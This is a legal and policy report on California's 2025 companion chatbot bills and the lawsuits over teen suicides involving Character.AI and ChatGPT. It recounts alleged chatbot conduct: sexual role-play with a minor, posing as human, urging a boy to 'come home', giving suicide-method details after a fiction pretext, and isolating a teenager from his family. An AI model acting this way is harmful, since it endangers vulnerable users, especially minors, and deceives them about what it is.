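# Teen deaths and lawsuits behind California's 2025 AI companion chatbot bills

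## Sewell Setzer's death and Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI

A companion chatbot is a program that keeps up a human-like, continuing relationship with its user, often in the voice of a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, but people also use general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT as companions. In 2025 California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, sought to make companies that offer them disclose that the chatbot is a machine and keep a procedure for users who speak of suicide, with extra safeguards for minors. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sought to keep children from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed AB 1064.

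A California bill starts in its author's house, the Senate (SB) or the Assembly (AB). Committees hear testimony and vote on the bill, and then the full house votes. The other house repeats the process, and if it amends the bill, the first house must agree to the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned.

The families whose cases lawmakers heard about had sued under older law. Megan Garcia, a mother in Orlando, Florida, brought wrongful death and product liability claims over the death of her son. In a wrongful death claim, relatives must show that someone's fault, such as a failure to take reasonable care, caused the death. For product liability, the plaintiff must show that the thing is a product, that its design was defective or its warnings inadequate, and that this caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff need not prove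 that the maker was careless.

### Sewell Setzer and the app

Character.AI is an app and website where users talk with "characters", chatbots that play celebrities, therapists, fictional figures or roles users write themselves. A large language model, software trained on vast amounts of text to continue a conversation, generates their replies. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company behind the app, Character Technologies, in November 2021.

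Most of what the public knows about Sewell Setzer III's use of Character.AI comes from his mother's side, in the *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* that her lawyers filed in federal court on October 22, 2024. According to the complaint, Sewell began using the app on April 14, 2023, two weeks after he turned fourteen. By May or June he was spending more time alone in his bedroom and had quit the school's junior varsity basketball team. He lost sleep and kept arriving late at school. Late in 2023 he started paying $9.99 a month for the premium version, using a cash card meant for vending-machine snacks. His parents took him to a therapist, who saw him five times that November and December and diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and advised him to spend less time on social media.

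Most of Sewell's conversations were with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one that played Daenerys Targaryen. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without her. On February 23, 2024, after he talked back to a teacher, his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He found it on February 28, exchanged a few messages with the Daenerys character, and died that evening at age 14.

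Garcia's case on causation relied on the fact that her son had been doing well but declined soon after he downloaded the app. It also relied on his therapist's view that some kind of addiction was behind the decline, although the therapist had social media in mind. The timing is evidence that the app caused the decline, but it is weak evidence because so much else changes in a fourteen-year-old's life. No court heard expert testimony on causation.

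### What Garcia alleged

The complaint had eleven counts. Four of them, two in strict liability and two in negligence, rest on allegations that the app's design was dangerous to minors and that the company did not warn anyone.

Garcia's main charge about the design was that the company unnecessarily made its characters seem human. They stuttered and wrote "Uhm" and "Heh". Before a reply appeared, the screen showed the three dots that mean a person is typing in ordinary messaging apps. Many characters said they were real people when users asked. Garcia also faulted the company for using training data that she said included toxic and sexually explicit material, and for having no real barrier to keep children out. Her lawyers said the company could have chosen safer designs, including an adults-only app, parental controls, a way to report harm, and characters without the human mannerisms.

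Users write many of Character.AI's characters, which gave the company a possible defense under Section 230, a federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. Garcia's lawyers argued in advance that the company's own model produced the characters' words, whatever a user had put in their descriptions, and they ran tests to show it. One tester created a character called "Clean Talker", instructed it never to curse, then asked it for a list of curse words, which it provided. The tests took about two hours and date from the summer of 2024, months after Sewell's death, so they are better evidence of how the app worked in general than of what he saw. The court did not base its ruling on Section 230.

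Garcia also faulted Character.AI for not adequately warning users of its dangers. Until about July 2024, the app stores listed it as suitable for children 12 and over; the rating then rose to 17. A line in small type inside the app said that everything characters say is made up. Garcia said the line was hard to see and that the characters contradicted it. She said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers.

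She also alleged that several characters, one of them posing as a teacher, engaged in sexual role-play with Sewell even though he had mentioned his age in chats. This supported a count of negligence per se, which treats the breach of a protective statute, in this case Florida's law on computer pornography and child exploitation, as negligence in itself. Garcia's complaint acknowledged a gap in the chat records. Users could rewrite a character's reply, which was then marked "edited", and some of Sewell's chats carried that mark. Her lawyers could not tell what the original replies had been and said that the company should have the records. The edits could have helped either side, since any text that Sewell had rewritten would not have been the model's.

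Garcia's gravest allegations were that after Sewell told the Daenerys character he was thinking of ending his life, it kept returning to the subject, and that one of its replies to his doubts read as encouragement. She also alleged that the company failed to offer help or notify his parents. In their last exchange, moments before his death, the character asked him to "come home" to it as soon as possible, and when he suggested doing so immediately, it urged him to. Those final messages do not mention death, and what they meant to Sewell depends on months of earlier role-play. That role-play was mixed. In another chat, he promised the character that he would keep living, and it asked him in return to stay faithful to it.

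Garcia's remaining counts accused the defendants of deceptive trade practices, because characters passed for real people and some for licensed therapists, and of unjust enrichment from Sewell's fees and personal data. She also claimed intentional infliction of emotional distress and the loss of her son's companionship. The wrongful death count and a survivor action, which pursues claims the dead person could have brought, relied on the wrongs alleged in the other counts. Besides damages, she asked for court orders, including ones requiring warnings to parents and the deletion of models that the company had built on improperly obtained data.

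Google was a defendant because the technology originated there. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model, which the company declined to release, citing its safety and fairness policies. Garcia alleged that the two left to build the product without those policies, and that Google then contributed enough money, staff and technology to count as a co-creator. Character Technologies became a Google Cloud customer in May 2023. In August 2024 Google licensed Character Technologies' model and rehired both founders in a $2.7 billion deal. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* cites a *New York Times* report in which a Google spokesperson responded that Google had access to the underlying models but not to Character.AI's products or data.

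### The defendants' answer

Garcia amended her complaint in November 2024, and Character Technologies moved to dismiss it on January 24, 2025. Garcia (2025) cited that motion in her written testimony to the US Senate that September.

The main defence was the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive speech as well as the right to speak. The company argued that its users have a right to read what the characters write, and that a lawsuit restricting the app would take that right away. The defendants compared chatting with a character to chatting with a computer-controlled figure in a video game or with another person on social media, both of which courts have protected. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, takes the company's side and adds that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

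The defendants also argued that Character.AI is a service, not a product, which would defeat the product liability claims. They answered the negligence claims by arguing that they had no special relationship with Sewell and so no legal duty to keep him from harming himself. Google added that it had not made or distributed the app and was only an investor and a supplier of services.

### Judge Conway's ruling of May 2025

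Federal judge Anne Conway addressed these arguments in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), signed on May 20 and filed the next day. She let every claim continue except intentional infliction of emotional distress. That claim failed because Florida law requires outrageous conduct, typically with physical contact, and because the conduct was directed at Sewell while his mother was not present.

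A motion to dismiss comes before the exchange of evidence. The judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decide whether they support a plausible legal claim. So when Conway wrote that Sewell "became addicted to the app", she was restating Garcia's allegation, not making a factual finding. Garcia would have had to prove her allegations at trial.

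Conway partly accepted the company's free-speech argument. She agreed that it could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But the defendants still had to show that the model's output is speech, and she thought they had relied on analogies without explaining them. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, but the defendants, she wrote, "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had questioned whether a platform that hands its moderation to an AI tool is still making a human, expressive choice. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The company could have raised the defence again with a fuller record, and a higher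 court might well have disagreed with her.

Conway held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions within it. Courts generally do not treat words, images and ideas as products, which is why earlier plaintiffs who blamed violence on video games had lost. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver sued, because the plaintiff blamed the app's distracting design rather than any idea in it. Conway applied the same reasoning. Missing age checks, missing reporting tools and the characters' human mannerisms count as design. The characters' remarks about sex and suicide, the most disturbing part of the case, look like content. Conway connected them to the design by reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. A jury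 would have had to decide whether that was true, and the defence would probably have contested this point most strongly.

Garcia had an easier time establishing a duty of care. Conway accepted that none of the defendants had custody of Sewell, which is the usual basis for a duty to prevent suicide, but found it enough that they had allegedly released an app whose risks they could foresee and control. Some other claims survived with little argument. The negligence per se claim, for example, went forward because neither side had offered more than bare assertions about whether the chats counted as simulated sexual activity under the statute.

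Google stayed in the case on two theories. The first was that it made a component of the app, and could be liable if its technology was built into the app and made it defective. Garcia alleged that the app was built on Google's architecture and could not have existed without Google's chips. Conway noted that similarity to LaMDA alone would not have been enough. The second theory, aiding and abetting, requires actual knowledge of the wrong. Conway found such knowledge plausible because Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had studied the dangers of such models. She also gave Garcia time to gather evidence on whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders. In August 2025, one founder again asked the judge to dismiss certain claims, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

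Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project called the decision "truly historic" in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). They presented the core issue as whether the language model is a defective product, which is broader than the distinction Conway drew. FIRE dismissed Conway's First Amendment analysis as cursory. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman expected the ruling to bring more suits but cautioned that a win at this point may offer "false hope" for the long run. Goldman's assessment was the better one, because a single trial judge had allowed the case to continue and other courts were free to disagree.

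### Limits on minors and the settlements

Other families had sued by then. In December 2024, two parents sued the same defendants on behalf of two young people (*Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act*, 2024). *Montoya v. Character Technologies* followed in September 2025.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters and introduce age checks. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the company saw this as setting a precedent for teen safety. The families' lawyers questioned how the company would carry it out and worried about how a sudden cut-off would affect children who had grown dependent on the characters. The change came amid mounting lawsuits and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the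 US consumer protection agency. It resembles one of the safer designs Garcia listed, which suggests that such a limit was feasible, though not that its absence caused Sewell's death.

On January 7, 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Clare Duffy's CNN article *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the defendants had also settled four other suits by families in New York, Colorado and Texas. According to Law360, the five cases included the suicides of two teenagers. In another case, Nolan wrote, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that killing parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. The parties have not disclosed the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability.

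Those filings described a settlement "in principle", which was not yet final. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or, for good cause, reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. That period ended in early April 2026. Whether the parties completed the agreement is unconfirmed. In October, Maggie Harrison Dupré (2026) described the suit as settled in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, but journalists had used the same word in January for the agreement in principle.

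On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies sought Chapter 11 protection, which lets a company reorganize or sell itself under court supervision. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. On November 4, the bankruptcy court approved bidding rules, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Because the settlement terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the company still owed the families anything when it filed.

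## Garcia's testimony in Sacramento, April to July 2025

Garcia first testified in Sacramento on April 8, 2025, before Judge Conway had ruled on whether her lawsuit could go ahead. She returned on April 29 and July 8, and across the three hearings she spoke twice for SB 243 and once for AB 1064. She did not mention the lawsuit at any of them, and nobody from Character.AI testified, so members heard her account of the chats with no reminder that the company was contesting the case.

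### April 8: the suicide protocol

Before the Senate Judiciary Committee met, Padilla held a press conference with Garcia. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots* quotes him saying children "cannot be used as guinea pigs", a line he repeated at the hearings. Character.AI told the outlet it took safety seriously, ran a separate model for minors and would welcome working with lawmakers.

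In his opening statement, according to the hearing transcript published by CalMatters, Padilla discussed research and other incidents before turning to Sewell's death. He cited a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which people who used chatbots more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This correlation does not show whether heavy use makes people lonely, since lonely people may also turn to chatbots more. The finding also does not address suicide. Padilla described the result accurately in April, but in July he cited it straight after calling companion chatbots a "dangerous catalyst" for people who are already struggling, a causal claim that the correlation does not support. A later floor analysis, the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), added a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users. The few who used it as a companion reported more loneliness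 and less social contact, but the survey does not show which came first.

Padilla then described two incidents with chatbots he did not name. In 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked for a fun challenge, and the chatbot suggested touching a penny to a live plug. In 2023, a chatbot advised researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to lie to her parents and go away with a 31-year-old man. In his account, neither incident grew out of a long attachment to a chatbot, and SB 243 had no rule against such answers. He also mentioned the chatbot that allegedly encouraged a boy to turn violent over limits on screen time. Both this allegation and Sewell's story came from pending lawsuits, but Padilla presented them as fact.

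Garcia testified the week after Sewell would have turned 16. She told the committee that he had told several characters he wanted to take his own life. She said that no crisis hotline appeared on the screen, nobody alerted his parents, and the character he was talking to stayed in its role and even asked whether he had a plan. Her account supported the bill's central requirement, a suicide protocol that had to include a referral to crisis services. She also praised the outside audits and the private right of action, which would let injured users sue, and called the bill "an important first step".

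Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, testified alongside Garcia. In the group's tests, companion chatbots had encouraged testers posing as teenagers to leave school, run away and hurt their parents. Torney told lawmakers that these chatbots differed from assistants like ChatGPT. The bill's opponents soon pressed that distinction much harder.

Senator Anna Caballero asked why the state did not "just ban the darn thing". Aisha Wahab thought three hours was too long between reminders that the chatbot is a machine, and suggested one every hour or 90 minutes. Thomas Umberg, the chair, had said before Garcia spoke that he would vote for the bill, though he thought it still needed significant work. The vote was 8–0 when he left the roll open for absent members.

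### April 29: a ban for children

AB 1064 went further. The version summarized in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) would have a state board sort AI products for children by risk. The prohibited category included human-like companion chatbots likely to make a child emotionally attached or to manipulate the child's behaviour in harmful ways. According to the CalMatters transcript, Bauer-Kahan told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that the bill did not yet do much except ban these chatbots. She cited a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from the day before, in which companion chatbots readily held sexual conversations with users who said they were children.

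Garcia adapted her account to the bill. She still spoke of a child who voiced suicidal thoughts and got no help, but she also told members about sexual role-play, often started by the chatbots, and about a company that used children's secrets to train its models. She said her son's death was "absolutely avoidable" and asked for a ban on emotionally manipulative chatbots, for parental consent before companies train AI on children's personal information, and for developers to assess and report risks.

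The ban fit Garcia's story better than anything in SB 243 because it targeted the attachment. SB 243 would have let a 14-year-old keep using the app, with reminders and a hotline number. The consent rule was less closely connected to Sewell's death. Garcia objected in her lawsuit to the company profiting from his data, but she did not explain to the committee how training AI on it had endangered him.

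The committee approved the bill that day, according to the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media (2025). The full Assembly passed it 59–12 on June 2 (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*, 2025).

### July 8: what SB 243 required by then

The Senate had meanwhile passed SB 243 by 28–5, and Padilla had amended it on July 3. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Companion Chatbots* (2025) sets out that text in detail. It covered any AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. It excluded customer-service bots. An operator would have to:

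- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique associated with compulsive use, or from encouraging people to use it more;
- tell every user, adult or child, that the chatbot is not human, at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that;
- keep the chatbot offline until it had a suicide and self-harm protocol, and publish the details;
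- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often it had detected suicidal thoughts in users, and how often the chatbot had raised the subject itself;
- submit to regular audits by an independent third party and post a summary of the results;
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

Anyone who suffered an actual injury from a violation could sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Some of the bill's details came from Senate Judiciary Committee staff, who had suggested in April that the auditor be independent and that a different agency receive the reports.

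Garcia and Padilla held another press conference on July 8, with Senators Josh Becker and Akilah Weber Pierson. That afternoon Garcia told the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee that a chatbot had "sexually groomed" her son, Sewell, for months and urged him to find a way to come home to it. She said it never referred him to a hotline or told him that it was an AI. She also pointed to the app's former age rating. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), she says Sewell might still be alive if a law requiring suicide protocols had existed when he used the app.

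Nobody can test Garcia's belief. By her account, Sewell stated his suicidal thoughts outright, so the protocol would have applied to those conversations. But a safeguard that depends on recognizing talk of suicide could have missed his final exchange, which did not mention death. The reminders that a chatbot is not human addressed her complaint that it never broke character. The July 3 text did not restrict sexual conversations with minors, so no provision addressed her most serious charge that day, sexual grooming.

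Members responded warmly, and Josh Lowenthal, who was chairing the hearing, said, "Your advocacy works." He and Gail Pellerin asked to become co-authors, as Senator Henry Stern had done in April, and LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) lists all three among the bill's sponsors. The committee passed the bill 11–1. Diane Dixon, the Republican vice chair, first voted no but changed her vote, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) records Carl DeMaio as the only no vote.

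### The Setzer case in the committee analyses

Before a hearing, committee staff write an analysis that explains the bill, its background and the arguments on each side. For SB 243, staff on both judiciary committees used Sewell's death to show why the bill was needed, but one committee's staff were more careful than the other's in describing what was alleged.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote in their analysis for the April hearing that people were blaming Sewell's relationship with a chatbot for his suicide. They quoted an Associated Press report that attributed much of the story to the lawsuit, and a long *New York Times* extract that presented the chats and his last moments as fact. The extract included a reply in which the character told Sewell not to talk that way and said it would not let him hurt himself, so members could see that the record was mixed. The floor analysis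 later reused this material, and both documents included Padilla's statement that the death had made it "evident" how dangerous the technology can be for children.

The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff, writing for July 15, left out any mention of the lawsuit and stated as fact that the chatbot had discouraged Sewell from seeking help. They also joined two of the chatbot's last messages into a single quotation, omitting what Sewell had written in between. They wrote that another chatbot had persuaded a Belgian man who died by suicide to sacrifice himself for the planet. According to the newspaper passage in the floor analysis, the man proposed this himself and the chatbot encouraged him.

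None of these analyses gave Character Technologies' response to the suit. The Assembly staff also left out Conway's May order, in which she considered whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, a question that bore directly on the bill's constitutional problems. A member who relied only on the July analysis would not have known that some of its claims were contested.

### The objections and the replies

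TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, led the opposition to SB 243, joined by the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). TechNet's witnesses said they shared the bill's aims but objected mainly to its definition of a companion chatbot. They argued that a definition based on what a system is "capable of" would cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which can hold human-like conversations and remember earlier ones. In April TechNet's Dylan Hoffman suggested covering only chatbots designed or intended for companionship. In July his colleague Robert Boykin asked whether a homework helper would count, and complained that the group's proposed amendments had made no progress.

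Assemblymember Chris Ward replied that what a chatbot does matters, not what kind of product it is. Padilla promised to keep refining the definitions. TechNet had a fair point about the text. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff described companion chatbots as "unlike" ChatGPT, but the bill did not make that distinction. However, the staff also cited harms linked to ChatGPT's underlying model in support of the bill, including its reported approval of a user's decision to stop taking psychiatric medication. If those harms justified the law, Ward's broader approach made more sense than TechNet's.

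The industry made a similar case against AB 1064. CCIA's Aodhan Downey said that the bill did not define "ongoing emotional attachment" or "harmful", and that the new board could keep adding to the list of prohibited risks. He predicted that companies would respond by shutting minors out of AI services. Chris Micheli, for the Civil Justice Association of California, argued that the bill gave the board too much of the legislature's power. Assemblymember John Harabedian, a father of three young children, answered that he had heard plenty of criticism but no alternative that would protect children. Bauer-Kahan asked opponents to send suggested wording as well as letters of opposition. She said that parents can buy a crib knowing that the government has banned the dangerous kind, but have no such assurance about digital tools.

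Opponents of SB 243 had warned in their letter about the cost of checking users' ages. At the July 8 hearing, Liz Ortega asked Boykin for a figure, which he did not have, and told him to bring figures for companies' profits as well. Lowenthal then pointed out that the bill did not require age checks. The opponents had reasoned that operators would need to know which users were minors in order to warn them, but an operator could show the warning to everyone.

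The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, raised a stronger objection on free-speech grounds. It argued that several provisions would face strict scrutiny, the test for most laws that regulate speech by its content. Under that test, the state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. EFF thought the limits on encouraging use would deprive adults of lawful speech based on thin evidence of addiction. It accepted that preventing suicide is probably a compelling interest, but called the protocol requirement too vague. It also objected to the warning about minors, saying that not every chatbot is dangerous to them.

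"I don't see the First Amendment issue, personally," Padilla said in April. By July he was working with committee staff to help the bill survive strict scrutiny. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff thought courts would probably uphold the reminders, since judges are more lenient about laws that require companies to disclose plain facts. They worried more about the annual reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court had blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. SB 243 would require much less, only counts of suicide-related exchanges, but the staff still saw a risk, and Padilla was willing to narrow the wording. The staff's constitutional analysis did not answer EFF's objections to the engagement limits or the protocol.

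At the July 15 hearing, Padilla himself acknowledged that federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, could derail the bill, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025). Days earlier, a federal judge had found that federal law probably preempted a California law on online sales of stolen goods. The Transparency Coalition's *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* (2025) quotes Padilla saying that states must lead because the federal government was not doing so. That argument would not help him in court.

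The industry also fought the private right of action. TechNet wanted only the attorney general to enforce the bill, so that companies could ask one regulator for guidance. Its coalition warned that people could sue over a glitch that delayed one of the reminders due every three hours. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff answered that a plaintiff would need to show a concrete injury, so a missed reminder that hurt nobody would not be enough. Caballero and Weber Pierson had said in April that they generally disliked private rights of action but would accept this one. Micheli had objected to AB 1064 on similar grounds, noting that individuals could seek punitive damages. But Bauer-Kahan had accepted amendments to that bill limiting private suits to the two highest risk categories.

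On July 15 Padilla conceded that California's courts were "on the verge of collapse" but insisted that victims needed a remedy specific to this harm. The Assembly Judiciary Committee voted 9–1 that day to approve SB 243, and the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 11–1 to approve AB 1064.

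## The Meta report and the Raine suit against OpenAI, August 2025

Garcia's case concerned an app built for role-play. In August 2025, while both bills awaited their final votes, Reuters published a report on Meta, and the Raine family sued OpenAI. Both companies were much larger than the app's developer.

### Meta's written rules

On August 14, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document ran to more than 200 pages, according to the text of the report in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. It set out what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

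Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to praise a child's looks, and one example marked as acceptable had a chatbot admiring the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. They prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules set out which replies Meta would tolerate, which were not necessarily the ones it preferred.

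Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said such conversations should never have been allowed, and that the company had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, although its lawyers and chief ethicist had approved the document. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta would not release the revised document, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted passages.

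The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers. The August report revealed that Meta's own written rules had permitted at least some of this. It did not show how often the chatbots held such conversations, and it did not concern a teenager's death.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry the next day, and later that month 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would be held responsible for harm to children. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who had written to Meta about chatbots in 2023, told the company in a letter published by his office that it "fundamentally has no regard for child safety".

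*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta settled claims by state attorneys general over teenagers' use of social media. Whether the settlement also covers Meta's chatbots is unconfirmed.

### Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita in Orange County, California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his devices afterwards and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. On August 26 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025) quotes many of the conversations, but the family's lawyers at Edelson PC chose the extracts, and no court has tested their account.

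Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He asked about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs, and later about universities and the rules for teenage drivers. Late that fall he told it that he was lonely and anxious, but felt nothing after the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. By the family's account, ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to explore his feelings, but did not suggest seeing a professional. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know suicide was possible. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone and that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch".

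The Raines allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave their son detailed information about suicide methods, sometimes also mentioning crisis services. When it resisted one question in March, he wrote that he was creating a character, and it answered. ChatGPT had already suggested fiction as a possible reason for asking. According to the complaint, he told it about four suicide attempts between March 22 and April 4.

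The Raines also allege that ChatGPT drew Adam away from his family. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam he let him see, while it had "seen it all". After he had a difficult talk with his mother, it told him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her for now. He then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. In the last days of his life, the Raines say, ChatGPT offered to help him write a letter to them and helped him take alcohol without their noticing. Hours before his death, it allegedly answered technical questions about the method he used.

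Other parts of the complaint help OpenAI. When Adam sent a series of openly suicidal messages, ChatGPT suggested that he reach out for help. After one attempt, it told him he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention. Adam also wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The Raines' case therefore depends more on what ChatGPT wrote after suggesting help than on any failure to suggest it.

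### Message counts and internal flags

The Raines' lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages and 1,275 in ChatGPT's. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores text and images for harmful content, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, which had stored his age as 16. Yet the software scored the last photograph he sent, which showed what he was about to use, at 0% for self-harm risk.

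The number of mentions is weak evidence that ChatGPT encouraged him, since a referral to a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The flags matter more because they could show what OpenAI knew. The lawyers describe them as real-time records but do not explain how they obtained internal scores before the two sides had exchanged evidence. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers. If the lawyers ran the messages through it after Adam's death, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected. That would support a negligence claim but would not prove that the company had noticed anything at the time.

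### The design allegations

Most of the complaint's design allegations concern GPT-4o, the model that generated ChatGPT's replies to Adam. OpenAI had turned on its memory feature by default, so details from one conversation could shape later ones. The Raines allege that GPT-4o used those details to build a psychological profile of their son and to seem to understand him better than any person could. They also blame its expressions of empathy, its tendency to flatter and agree with users, and its offers to keep talking, which it made even after he asked about suicide.

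The lawyers quoted OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence that the model flattered users. OpenAI was describing an update it released in late April 2025, after Adam had died. The statement shows that training could push the model towards flattery, but it does not describe the version he used.

The Raines argued that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer by having it end conversations about self-harm, just as it refused requests for the full text of copyrighted books. The comparison works for requests for information about self-harm methods, which ChatGPT could have refused in the same way. It is less convincing for a teenager who says he feels hopeless, because ending that conversation might leave him with no help. In a September 2025 open letter, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell such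 users that it is not human and direct them to someone they trust or a crisis line.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's launch to May 13, 2024, the day before a Google event, and compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. They cite results that OpenAI published with its next major model, GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The scores came from different sets of tests, so conversation length alone may not explain the gap, but the perfect score poorly predicted how the model behaved in harder conversations.

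### The seven causes of action

Four of the seven causes of action are product claims. They allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines argue that GPT-4o fails both tests.

The fifth claim, under the state's unfair competition law, accuses OpenAI of business practices that violate the criminal ban on encouraging suicide and the licensing rules for psychologists. The last two are a wrongful death claim and a survival action. Garcia had also brought both.

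The parents sought compensation and punitive damages. They also asked the court to order age checks, parental consent for minors, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, alerts to parents, and quarterly independent audits. Of these measures, the July text of SB 243 contained only outside audits.

### What the amended complaint added

In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm twice. Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* compares three versions of the guidelines on how ChatGPT should behave:

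- The 2022 guidelines told it to refuse requests for certain inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm.
- On May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI published the Model Spec, a new rulebook. It told ChatGPT to make users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation".
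- On February 12, 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The rules still prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm.

The family's lawyers argue that the first change replaced a firm refusal with an instruction to keep talking, and that OpenAI made it to hold users' attention. If a jury agreed, the Raines would have a stronger case for punitive damages, which require more than carelessness. But the lawyers read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, and the text they quote is narrower. It covers content that promotes or depicts self-harm, which a teenager who says he feels suicidal is not clearly asking for. The amended complaint also still alleges that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, which weakens the claim that OpenAI had abandoned refusals.

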